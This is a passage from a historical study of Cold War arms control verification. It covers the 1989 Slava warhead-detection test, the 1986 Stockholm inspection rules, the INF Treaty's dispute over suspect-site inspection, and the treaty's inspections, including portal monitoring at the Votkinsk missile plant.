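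Kokeyev and Androsov report that by September 1989 the negotiators had agreed that the protocol to the 1974 treaty would provide for seismic measurement, in-hole measurement and on-site inspection. For five years, each side could make in-hole measurements of at least two of the other's tests a year, and of one a year after that. The presidents signed the protocols in June 1990, and the treaties entered into force that December. The Americans never used their new rights at Semipalatinsk, because the last test there had taken place on 19 October 1989, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. The site closed in August 1991.

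### A warhead in the Black Sea

Velikhov and Cochran then took on a harder problem, verifying limits on nuclear cruise missiles carried by ships. Moscow and Washington disagreed about whether anyone could do this, and the US Navy refused to confirm or deny which of its ships had nuclear weapons aboard. On 5 July 1989, off Yalta, the Soviet Navy let Cochran's team bring radiation detectors onto the cruiser Slava, which was carrying a single nuclear cruise missile for the test. Neither government had knowingly let outsiders bring such a precise gamma-ray detector close to one of its warheads before. Hoffman writes that the hosts had rehearsed for weeks because they worried that the Americans would learn how the warhead worked.

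The most precise instrument, a germanium detector, measured gamma rays at the top of the launch tube. In ten minutes, it recorded the signatures of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential materials of a nuclear weapon. The team calculated that it could probably have identified them from up to four metres away, without learning the details of the warhead's design. A Soviet team also used a detector on a helicopter to measure neutrons.

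The conditions made detection easy because the launcher stood above the deck with no shielding and everyone knew where the warhead was. A navy could hide a warhead deep inside a ship. Even so, the gamma-ray result suggested that inspectors could check for a warhead without learning its secrets if they could get within a few metres of it. The Soviet government was offering that access, but the US Navy was unwilling to offer the same.

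### Did the scientists open the way?

Hoffman sees the Kazakhstan stations as proof that scientists could break through Cold War secrecy "on their own". The order of events gives his view some support. The stations came before the Stockholm agreement on military exercises and two years before American officials measured a Soviet test. The Los Angeles Times editorial *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow approved the project shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss how to verify a test ban.

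The Soviet leadership wanted the project for its campaign against testing, so "on their own" goes too far. In the July resolution, the Central Committee told its propaganda department to promote the project, publish an interview with Velikhov in Pravda and show the American scientists on television. A leading Soviet scientist said openly that the aim was to convince sceptics, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. According to the newspaper's *Seismology Experts*, one of the American seismologists strongly suspected motives "other than just scientific" but thought the experiments worth doing anyway.

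Velikhov depended heavily on the leadership's approval. In February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range where the Pentagon claimed the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee refused within a week, after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Khrushchev had had the same worry in 1955. Velikhov got permission to show members of Congress the Krasnoyarsk radar that September, but he could not take Americans to Sary Shagan until July 1989, three days after the Slava experiment. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist on that trip, called the lasers "sort of a relic".

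The stations still matter as a precedent, despite the propaganda motive. To make his case for a test ban, Gorbachev had to let foreigners live and take measurements near a closed military area, and his officers had to find a way to manage them. That probably made the official visits of 1988 easier to accept. The precedent explains less about what those visitors were allowed to do, because the Reagan administration had demanded the in-hole measurements, which Soviet experts and Cochran had both criticised.

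## The 1986 Stockholm agreement on inspecting military exercises

The American seismologists were in Kazakhstan by invitation, and their Soviet hosts could have the instruments switched off. That same summer, Soviet diplomats in Stockholm were negotiating an agreement that would let foreign officers inspect Soviet troops in the field even if Moscow objected. The talks had begun on 17 January 1984 among 35 states: the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania.

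### Why the conference stalled

The conference was supposed to improve on the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which had weak rules on military exercises. The Act called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops and left the host to decide whether to invite observers. On Soviet territory it applied only within 250 kilometres of the border. In 1981, during the crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union held an exercise with about 100,000 troops without giving notice. When the US government complained, the Soviet government replied that the exercise was outside the 250-kilometre zone. Robert Barry, the chief American delegate in Stockholm, described the exchange to the US government's Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which printed his account in *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986).

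The 35 states had agreed in Madrid in 1983 that any new measures must be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and valid across Europe as far as the Ural Mountains. A week into the Stockholm conference, NATO proposed six measures, including annual forecasts of exercises, 45 days' notice, compulsory invitations to observers, and on-site inspection. The Warsaw Pact wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and a treaty on the non-use of force. It also proposed nuclear-free zones and a freeze on military spending. The two sides spent the first eighteen months arguing about which kind of measure the conference was for, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*.

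Moscow had reasons to keep the Stockholm talks going without agreeing to much. Its negotiators had just walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles, and Stockholm was the only East–West arms control forum still working. Lundin, a junior Swedish diplomat at the time, writes in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (2019) that Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, had instructions to muddle through. At the opening of the Stockholm talks, Gromyko, then foreign minister, dismissed inspection as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence".

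The military had a more specific objection. Grinevsky tried to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Akhromeyev's predecessor at the General Staff, that giving notice of exercises would help expose NATO's aggressive policies. By Grinevsky's account, which Lundin quotes, Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres. Five arrows ran into West Germany, and hatching along the border marked where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. Ogarkov explained that Soviet forces practised attacking because they did not intend to wait as they had in 1941. The story is almost too neat to believe, but it makes the resistance easy to understand, because if exercises rehearsed the war plan, observers would learn something about it.

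A trade slowly got the conference moving. In 1984 Western governments offered to discuss the non-use of force if the East would discuss concrete measures. In September 1985 the American and Soviet ambassadors drafted an agenda on that basis, and the other delegations accepted it in October. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* shows from British, French and American archives that the agenda left out the nuclear declarations.

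### The Soviet moves of 1986

Gorbachev made the first concession in his statement of 15 January, when he offered to postpone discussion of naval activities. Soviet negotiators had wanted advance notice of independent naval exercises, but NATO refused because it read the Madrid terms as covering ships only when they took part in an activity on land. Gorbachev was unlikely to win this demand, but giving it up removed an obstacle.

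Gorbachev had also accepted on-site inspection in principle that day, but his delegates in Stockholm continued to refuse it. After a hearing in March, Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the delegates said Gorbachev's offer applied to arms control and disarmament. They said inspection was not "appropriate" for confidence-building measures, which removed no weapons. This was more or less the Soviet argument of the 1950s that inspection without disarmament is espionage. Barry expected the delegates to accept inspection eventually, because Moscow wanted a second round of talks, on disarmament, and would not get one without an agreement in Stockholm.

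Relations between Washington and Moscow worsened that spring, and most diplomats at the conference put the chance of success at 50 percent or lower. Britain and West Germany then began drafting a compromise. The West German draft, finished by 25 June, proposed stronger rules for observers instead of inspection. The British were also prepared to make concessions on inspection, and according to Kosaka, the joint package that reached the Soviet ambassador in July did not include it.

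The Politburo had discussed inspection on 26 June, and Gorbachev had sided with Grinevsky, who favoured it, against Akhromeyev. Soviet diplomats soon began to hint that they would accept it. Barry later credited the outcome to allied unity, but the allies were less united on inspection than he suggested. Two of the largest NATO members were preparing to accept an agreement without it just as the Soviet leadership was moving towards it. The Americans did insist on inspection, and Gorbachev presumably knew that they would not sign without it.

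Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, concludes that Chernobyl was not the decisive impetus for the agreement, and credits Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky with overcoming the KGB and the military. Barry's forecast gives some support to the conclusion about Chernobyl, because he predicted the concession solely from the Soviet interest in a second conference, which predated the accident.

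Grinevsky made the change public on 19 August, the first day of the final session. "We could . . . agree to the conduct of on-site inspections," he told the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*. He mentioned a quota of one or two inspections a year that his government would have to accept. He would allow inspections only of the kinds of activity that required notice, not of every troop movement outside barracks.

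Akhromeyev then addressed the conference in person, wearing civilian clothes and speaking as first deputy defence minister. He changed into uniform for a news conference afterwards. He was the first chief of the Soviet General Staff to visit a Western country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*.

Accounts of Akhromeyev's visit differ slightly. The newspaper places it at the end of August and treats it as the real breakthrough. Kosaka dates it to late August and says Akhromeyev announced that the Soviet Union would accept inspection, although Grinevsky had already announced this on the 19th. A short item in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), dated 2 September, reports that NATO had welcomed the Soviet agreement "last Friday", 29 August. If NATO was responding to Akhromeyev, he probably spoke that day or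 shortly before. Although he was repeating the main concession, his appearance mattered because his staff had the most to lose and he was now publicly committed to inspection.

### The last bargain

Akhromeyev offered two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft, with restricted military areas excluded. NATO asked for five in each country, in aircraft from a neutral state such as Sweden or Switzerland. The two sides also disagreed about how large an exercise had to be before the host was required to give notice of it.

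| Issue | Soviet position | NATO position | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a state must accept each year | Two | Five | Three, with no more than one from the same state |
| Aircraft | The host's | A neutral state's | Chosen by mutual agreement |
| Size of exercise that requires notice | 18,000 troops | 6,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |

In negotiating the annual limit, the Warsaw Pact wanted to cap how many inspections each state received, while NATO wanted to cap how many each state could request. NATO had sixteen members and the Pact had seven, so NATO could have sent many more teams under its own formula. Even with one request per member each year, the Soviet Union could have faced sixteen inspections. British and Soviet diplomats agreed to cap inspections received, as the Soviets wanted, but at a higher number than Moscow had offered.

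The two sides also disagreed over whose aircraft inspectors would use. Moscow feared espionage, and NATO feared that the host would supply defective planes. On 17 September, two days before the deadline, the New York Times reported that Washington was ready to accept Soviet aircraft. Barry called the leak damaging, but he doubted that he would have won neutral aircraft anyway, because the East was planning to let time run out on the proposal. West Germany supplied deliberately vague wording about choosing the aircraft by mutual agreement. Barry understood this to mean the host's aircraft, and the Americans relied on other safeguards, which let inspectors choose the flight path, depart from it to look at something, and check the navigation instruments.

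The last point the delegates settled was the size of exercises. The Madrid terms required them to finish on 19 September, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the document on the 22nd.

### How an inspection worked

The rules for inspecting military exercises are in the *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), published by the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki process. They would have applied if, in 1987, American satellites had photographed several hundred tanks gathering in Belarus and Moscow had announced nothing.

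The agreement required the Soviet Union to give every other participating state 42 days' written notice of a land exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if they were organised as a division or as two or more brigades or regiments. For amphibious landings and parachute drops, the threshold was 3,000 troops. The Soviet Union also had to invite two observers from each state if an exercise involved at least 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops. The observers followed a programme arranged by the host. To see an exercise that the host had not declared, another state had to request an inspection.

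The United States sends a request that gives its reasons, the coordinates of the area it wants to inspect, and whether its team will work from the ground, the air or both. The area can be no larger than an army-level exercise would need. The Soviet Union must reply within 24 hours, and it must agree unless it has already accepted its quota of inspections. It may dispute the American reasons, but the dispute cannot delay the visit.

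Up to four inspectors may enter the country within 36 hours of the request. They bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, and can split into two groups. Soviet escorts stay with them throughout. The inspection ends within 48 hours of their arrival in the area, so the procedure can take three and a half days, plus the journey from the border. Afterwards the United States must send its report to all the participating states.

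The inspectors may not enter sensitive points, defence installations, ships, aircraft or military vehicles, so they can count tanks but not look inside them. A host could abuse this exception, so the document requires restricted areas to be as few and as small as possible. It also forbids states to restrict areas where notifiable exercises can take place, except for small installations within them.

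The Stockholm agreement allowed a limited number of challenge inspections each year. They were only moderately intrusive, because Soviet bases and the interiors of Soviet weapons stayed closed to inspectors.

### First inspections and their limits

The document took effect on 1 January 1987. That August, American officers used it to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. In August 1988, four West German officers spent three days inspecting Soviet and East German troops in East Germany. They could inspect both because the document covered any foreign forces in the chosen area as well as the host's own. Each inspection counted against the quota of the country visited, so inspecting Soviet troops abroad did not use up any of the three visits allowed on Soviet territory.

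Soviet and East German observers also attended large exercises in West Germany from 1987. Some had never been to a Western country, and Lundin remembers them passing well-kept villages with Mercedes and BMWs parked outside the houses. When an East German colonel asked a West German soldier on a tank where he came from, the soldier answered "Drüben," meaning the other side of the border, and nobody spoke.

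Three visits a year could not rule out a surprise attack, and few of those involved claimed that they could. When members of the American commission asked Barry about the 36-hour wait, he answered that Soviet forces would need well over 36 hours to prepare a major move against Budapest or Warsaw, but that inspection would help deter such a move, not prevent it. The rules were also looser for exercises called without warning to the troops taking part. A state had to give notice of these only when they began, and did not have to invite observers if they lasted no more than 72 hours. The West had asked for this exception to protect its own readiness training.

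The document was politically binding, but it was not a treaty. Barry described it as a solemn undertaking and said that if one side breached it, the other side could inspect or suspend its own obligations. A government willing to accept the political consequences could still break the rules, and he told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that nothing would prevent Moscow from doing so. NATO had also failed to obtain an annual exchange of data on the forces stationed in Europe, so inspectors had less information to compare with what they saw.

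Officers outside the Soviet Union also disliked inspection. Lundin writes that the military establishments of several countries strongly resisted it. In the neutral states, officers worried that the new rules would limit defensive preparations. Western commanders were uneasy about foreign observers at exercises that practised bringing in reinforcements. Communist secrecy therefore seems to be only part of the explanation for the resistance. Armies in open societies also had plans to protect, though their governments had much less trouble overruling them.

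Lundin thinks the inspections mattered mainly as a breakthrough in principle, and the Soviet position of March 1986 supports him. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors even though the Stockholm Document did not remove a single tank. The document was the first East–West agreement to let foreigners inspect Soviet military activities, but it was a modest beginning. Barry wrote to the commission's chairman in November that inspections for an arms reduction agreement would have to be more demanding. They would have to reach the missile bases and factories that the Stockholm rules kept closed.

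## The 1987 missile treaty talks and Washington's retreat from inspection anywhere

The talks on medium-range missiles raised the question of access to bases and factories, because the missiles spent much of their time indoors. In 1977 the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres. NATO responded from late 1983 by stationing American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan agreed in principle that each side could keep 100 warheads on such missiles, none of them in Europe. They also agreed in principle to exchange data, watch each other's missiles being destroyed, and allow on-site inspection of those that remained. But Gorbachev made all of this conditional on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence research programme,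 and Reagan refused them.

### The decision to negotiate separately

In early February 1987 Akhromeyev was still defending this linkage. He told a visiting group from the Council on Foreign Relations, including former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, that Moscow wanted to settle medium-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defence as one package. The visitors replied that the package would block any progress.

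Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies in the party leadership, analysed the visit in a memorandum dated 25 February. The National Security Archive (2019) calls the memorandum the most powerful single argument for separating the missile talks. Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics. The scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and the right wing was strong in his administration, so Moscow would need a major new initiative to get any agreement before he left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its reputation in Europe, and a new offer on missiles would offset some of that damage.

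The Politburo agreed the next day. Gromyko formally made the proposal, although the Archive suspects that the leaders had settled the matter before the session. Everyone spoke in favour, including Sokolov, the defence minister, who later attacked the treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton add in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Gorbachev had become less afraid of SDI by then, partly because Velikhov and other scientists doubted that it would work. Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

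The Archive's summaries of the memorandum and the session do not list inspection among the reasons for the decision. But the decision made inspection urgent, because a separate missile treaty could be ready within the year and would need rules on who could inspect what.

### The American demand

The fullest record of the talks is the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a secret history that American officials wrote for the Senate. It dates the American draft treaty to 4 March and the detailed verification terms to 12 March, after long consultations with the allies. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact* also describes the verification terms as a later addition that completed the draft.

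Most of the terms applied to declared facilities. Each side would list its missiles and the places where it kept them, and inspectors would check the lists, watch the missiles being destroyed and monitor some sites permanently. But the Americans also wanted short-notice inspections of "suspect sites", places on neither side's list. An administration official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*) that the host would have to admit inspectors "on demand" and could not refuse.

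There was a practical case for a complete ban, which would be easier to verify than a limit. Under the Reykjavik formula, the Soviet Union could keep 33 SS-20s, with three warheads each. If an American satellite photographed one on a road in Siberia, the photograph would not prove a violation, because the missile might be one of the 33 or an undeclared 34th. The Soviet Union could also legally go on making spare parts, training crews and testing missiles, and any of these activities could serve a hidden force as well as the declared one. The Soviet diplomats Kokeyev and Androsov later wrote that a treaty with leftover missiles would have needed far more thorough verification than a complete ban.

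People in Washington called the demand "anywhere, anytime", which was not quite accurate. By June, the American text set a quota on suspect-site inspections and limited them to facilities that the two governments owned or operated. In practice, these were challenge inspections that the inspected side could not refuse. The ownership rule also favoured the United States, because the Soviet state owned almost every building large enough to hide a missile, while private companies owned many American weapons factories.

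### What Moscow accepted

The National Security Archive writes that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting an "any time and place" inspection proposal of March 1987. But Savranskaya and Blanton, who both work there, write that Moscow itself introduced the "anytime anywhere" principle in late March, and that this went well beyond anything Washington was proposing or would accept.

According to the American record, the US delegation had proposed suspect-site inspection by 12 March, so Moscow could not have introduced the idea later that month.

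It is harder to say whether Moscow accepted it. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Soviet delegates in Geneva spent the rest of March asking detailed questions about the American draft and revealed almost nothing about their own position. On 14 April, Gorbachev met George Shultz, the American secretary of state, in Moscow. When Shultz raised his concerns about verification, Gorbachev offered what the National Security Archive describes as the deepest and most comprehensive regime, beyond what the United States was ready for. He also made a concession on a shorter-range missile, the Oka, that angered his generals. Two days later he told the Politburo the conversation had been "good but empty".

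The Soviet draft treaty, which followed on 27 April, contained most of the American measures in some form but left out inspection of suspect sites. The American agency that reports this had an interest in making its own side look stricter, but Kokeyev and Androsov, who had the opposite interest, confirm the omission. They write that the American draft allowed inspection of any facility under suspicion, while the Soviet draft allowed it only in the areas where missiles were deployed and at certain other facilities.

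So both accounts are partly wrong. Gorbachev seems to have accepted very intrusive inspection in principle, in public and in conversation, while his negotiators kept the most demanding part of it out of the treaty text. Soviet delegates in Stockholm had similarly kept refusing inspections a year earlier, just after Gorbachev endorsed them.

Savranskaya and Blanton do have a point when they say that Moscow went further than Washington. It did so on different sites:

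| Sites | American position by June | Soviet draft and later demands |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites on home territory | Government sites where missiles might be, within a quota | Not included |
| Test ranges | Excluded | Included |
| American bases abroad | Only in countries that hosted the missiles | In any country |
| Private factories | Excluded | Included |

Soviet delegates also complained that the Americans wanted to monitor only the perimeter and gates of some facilities. In public, Soviet officials claimed that their approach was more intrusive because it would let them inspect any American base or factory anywhere. Moscow risked little by demanding this, since it had no private arms companies and far fewer bases abroad. It had much more to lose from the American demand for access to suspect sites, because of the concern for secrecy that had shaped its policy since the 1950s.

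### The American retreat

Soviet negotiators finally began to explain their verification position in detail between 16 June and 2 July. On 22 July Gorbachev accepted the "double global zero", under which both countries would destroy all their ground-launched missiles of medium and shorter range, in Asia as well as Europe. He added that the verification procedures would have to change.

Washington then reconsidered its own demand. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, any right of inspection would be reciprocal, so officials weighed what they might learn in the Soviet Union against the drawbacks of letting Soviet inspectors into "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" in the United States. They decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better.

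The history names no agency or company that objected, but the two categories indicate whose interests were at stake. Sensitive facilities would include intelligence headquarters, weapons laboratories and plants working on secret programmes unconnected with these missiles. Searches of private property raised a different problem, because the government would be giving a foreign power access to places the government did not own. The American text of June covered only government facilities, so the worry about private property suggests that officials doubted they could keep that limit when the Soviets were demanding access to private factories.

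Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany also had a stake, because they had agreed to host the American missiles and Soviet inspectors would therefore be entitled to visit their territory. Kokeyev and Androsov call the American reaction to the Soviet demands about third countries "extremely painful". The United States consulted the five governments on the inspection rules before showing them to the Soviet delegation, and the rules included protections for the host countries' sovereignty. The allies clearly wanted limits on inspections in their own countries, but it is much less clear whether any of them pressed Washington to give up suspect-site inspection on American soil.

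On 14 September the US delegation presented a revised treaty with simpler verification terms and a detailed protocol on inspections. The Americans now concentrated on thorough access to declared sites. They wanted inspectors to arrive within hours of naming a site and to look inside any building or container that could hold a banned missile, stage or launcher.

The reversal was convenient for Moscow because Soviet officials had been claiming since the spring that they wanted stricter inspection than the Americans did, and now the Americans had given up their own strictest demand. Kokeyev and Androsov were still using the reversal in 1990, when they wrote that there was "no form of control" the Soviet Union would refuse if it were reciprocal.

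In Geneva, however, Soviet negotiators were more cautious. They resisted short-notice inspections, arguing that the host needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. They also assumed at first that inspectors would only count the missiles and launchers the host showed them. They gave way on both points before the end of the year. Their resistance to surprise visits even at sites Moscow had already declared suggests that Moscow was not ready for inspection anywhere at any time.

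### Was the demand meant to fail?

Critics of the Reagan administration charged that it had asked for inspection anywhere because it expected Moscow to refuse. A participant in the talks made the same charge about part of the administration. He recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that substantial groups in Washington wanted no agreement and argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections that were "deliberately unrealistic". He asked readers to imagine Soviet inspectors in the White House basement.

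Some of what officials said in 1987 fits this. When the Los Angeles Times reported the plan in March, its source conceded that the Soviet Union could ask to see CIA headquarters. He expected "mutual restraint", because the United States could ask to see KGB headquarters in return. That is a weak safeguard for a secret building, and it suggests that the administration had not thought hard about receiving inspectors. The objection that eventually led Washington to drop the demand also applied from the start, since CIA headquarters was as sensitive in March as in September.

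But there were also real practical reasons for the demand, and they became much weaker in July. Under a complete ban, a single SS-20 on a Siberian road would prove a violation. American negotiators had told Soviet officials in Moscow in April that this would make verification simpler. They still wanted suspect-site inspection then, so they did not invent the argument later to cover a retreat.

Washington also kept asking for suspect-site inspection where it had a similar reason to want it. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said in a December 1987 speech that Moscow had agreed to it in principle for START, the planned treaty on long-range weapons. Both sides would keep thousands of warheads under START, so an inspector would again have to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones. The speech is in a CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*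 (1988).

The hardliners' views are harder to interpret. Richard Perle, a leading arms control sceptic who had been a senior Pentagon official until that year, telephoned the White House on 18 November. Dawson (1987), in *Telephone Conservation with Richard Perle, 11/18*, reports him saying that he might not be able to support the treaty because an "almost frantic negotiating climate" was leading the Americans to give ground on verification. Perle may have meant this, but someone who had wanted the demand for inspection anywhere to block a treaty would have made the same complaint once Washington dropped it.

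The timing also leaves the reason for the retreat unclear. If fear of Soviet acceptance had been the only reason, Washington might have retreated soon after Gorbachev's offer of 14 April, but suspect-site inspection was still in the American text in June. But the detailed Soviet position and the agreement on a complete ban arrived within about five weeks of each other, so either could have prompted the change. Most likely, some supporters of the demand wanted strict verification of a treaty that would leave missiles in place, while others expected Moscow to say no. Neither group had to face the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American buildings until an agreement was close.

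### What the two sides signed

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Its inspectors could visit only sites on the lists the two sides exchanged, including sites where missile work had since ended. They had no right to visit an undeclared site, even if it looked suspicious.

Nitze admitted a week later that this left a gap. He said that only anywhere-anytime inspection without a right of refusal could offer any hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, and that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in the American interest. He argued that the gap was tolerable because the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train crews to use them or maintain their bases without being detected, and the missiles would soon have little military value without this work. Others in the government were more worried. In February 1988 the New York City Tribune,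 in an article kept in the same CIA file, cited unnamed sources who said that the defence secretary and the country's top military officer had asked the head of military intelligence to lower his estimate of the SS-20 force, which the Soviet Union had declared to be 650 missiles.

The text in the U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* (1987) provides for six kinds of inspection, with the dates counted from the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988:

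| Inspection | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Days 30 to 90 | Check the declared numbers of missiles, launchers and equipment |
| Closeout | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled elimination | Confirm that missile activity there has ended |
| Elimination | While missiles and launchers are being destroyed | Confirm that the host follows the agreed methods |
| Completion | After the destruction of training missiles and some other items | Confirm that they are gone |
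| Quota | For 13 years, with visits to current sites from day 90 | Count what is at a declared site, or check that a former site is still out of use |
| Portal monitoring | For up to 13 years, from day 30 | Check what leaves one missile plant in each country |

Portal monitoring, an American idea, almost disappeared from the treaty because it seemed unnecessary once both sides had agreed to stop making the missiles. In October, the Soviet side disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked like that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. An inspector could not easily tell the two stages apart by eye. Soviet negotiators themselves proposed that Americans keep permanent watch at the Votkinsk plant, which assembled the SS-25 and had assembled the SS-20. In return, Soviet inspectors could watch a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made stages for the Pershing II. Each side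 could station thirty inspectors, who could use imaging equipment on every missile canister leaving the plant and have up to eight canisters a year opened.

Because of the same resemblance, the treaty also made SS-25 bases easier to check by satellite. Up to six times a year, for no more than three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at one of these bases and display the missiles outside. The Soviets had six hours to comply and had to leave everything in view until twelve hours after the request.

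Other missile factories stayed closed to inspectors. Kokeyev and Androsov list three in the United States that the Soviet Union could monitor only by national technical means. Two were for cruise missiles and one was for an older Pershing. Launch sites for research rockets were also exempt from inspection.

Quota inspections were the main safeguard against missiles returning to a declared site after the first counts. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over thirteen years. It could use no more than half of a year's quota in any one allied country that had hosted missiles.

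## Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory and the missile bases

Inspections under the INF Treaty began on 1 July 1988. That day, 29 American inspectors landed in Moscow and 72 Soviet inspectors landed at an air base in California, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Most had come to count missiles at bases and depots, while the others were going to live outside a missile plant.

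According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the 35 states in the Stockholm agreement carried out five inspections in 1987, the agreement's first year, while the INF Treaty gave two states the right to more than 340 in its first full year. Harahan was the official historian of the American inspection agency, so he knows the procedures well but is probably less critical of the agency than an outsider would be.

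### The two agencies

Neither country had an organisation for this work. On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. Harahan reports early estimates that the agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had been army attaché in Moscow. One of his three deputies came from the FBI and dealt with counterintelligence, since the agency also had to escort Soviet inspectors around American sites. Lajoie told reporters in Utah that the escorts would make sure the visitors did "what they have to, but no more".

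On the Soviet side, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a Defence Ministry office under General Vladimir Medvedev, ran both the inspections and the escorts. The exception was Votkinsk, where, according to Richter, the Ministry of Defence Industry managed the American post. The Soviet officials who dealt with the Americans at the gate therefore worked for the ministry that had to ship missiles on time.

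### Counting and destroying the missiles

In July and August 1988 the two sides checked each other's lists. American teams of ten visited 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31 visits to American ones. Special teams also measured and weighed each type of missile, and their figures became the standard for later inspections.

Quota inspections began at the end of August. Base commanders had little warning, according to the timetable Richter sets out. The American government gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was flying to Moscow but did not say where it wanted to go. The team named a site between 4 and 24 hours after landing. Once it did, Soviet officials had one hour to stop all missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors posted people at the exits and had 24 hours to check every building, container and vehicle that could hold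 a banned item.

Richter calls these visits "anytime, anywhere", but Lajoie said in 1988 that the treaty did not allow inspections anytime and anywhere, and that inspectors could vouch only for the site they had visited.

By June 1994, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), the two sides had carried out these numbers of inspections, not counting the permanent posts:

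| Inspection | American, at Soviet or former Soviet sites | Soviet or Russian, at American sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 100 | 27 |
| Quota | 105 | 105 |

The first three rows are uneven mainly because the Soviet Union had about four times as many sites. The last row is equal because both sides used every quota visit they had, even after the missiles were gone and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

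Destroying the missiles took just under three years. Soviet crews blew up most of the SS-20s at a test range near the Caspian Sea. They destroyed another 72 by launching them without warheads from two bases in Siberia, a method the treaty let each side use for up to 100 missiles during the first six months. American crews burned the Pershing rocket motors and crushed the casings, and they cut up the cruise missiles at an air base in Arizona. Inspectors from the other side watched and signed for each batch.

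| Soviet missiles | Destroyed | American missiles | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-12 | 718 | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| SS-20 | 654 | Pershing II | 234 |
| SS-23 | 239 | Pershing IA | 169 |
| SS-4 | 149 | | |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 | | |
| SS-5 | 6 | | |
| Total | 1,846 | Total | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 on 12 May 1991, but the inspectors had not seen a single nuclear warhead destroyed. Each side removed the warheads and guidance equipment before sending the missiles to be destroyed, and the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling warheads.

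### The gate at Votkinsk

Votkinsk was a closed city of 100,000 people, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Its missile plant had assembled both banned shorter-range ballistic missiles and the banned SS-20, and it still made the permitted SS-25. The SS-20 and SS-25 had similar-looking first stages and canisters of similar size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. An SS-20 could therefore have left the plant in an SS-25 canister.

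The missiles differed further up. The SS-20 had two stages, and its second stage was 2.87 metres long. The SS-25 had three, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long. The Americans at the gate had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed canister inside a closed railcar. They did it in this order:

1. Anything large enough to hold an SS-20 had to leave through one gate, which had one road and one railway line. Sensors covered two smaller exits, and inspectors patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter.
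2. The plant declared in advance any shipment that was large enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage, and stated that it contained nothing banned.
3. Inspectors measured the truck or railcar. If it was big enough to matter, they could look inside.
4. If the plant said that a railcar held an SS-25, inspectors climbed in and measured the canister.
5. They then passed the railcar through CargoScan, a very large X-ray machine, to measure the missile's second stage.
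6. Up to eight times a year, they could require the plant to open a canister so that they could look at the missile itself.

They had no right to enter the plant.

CargoScan was not working until March 1990, so for the first twenty months the Americans relied on outside measurements and the eight openings. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and the inspectors picked eight canisters at random. They would have a one in ten chance of finding a single hidden SS-20. If ten were hidden among the 80, they would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one, which would be enough to prove a violation. If these invented but not absurd numbers are roughly right, the openings would have deterred the Soviets from trying to rebuild the force, but not from smuggling out one or two missiles. CargoScan was supposed to close that gap by checking every missile, and Washington did not consider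 the monitoring fully operational without it.

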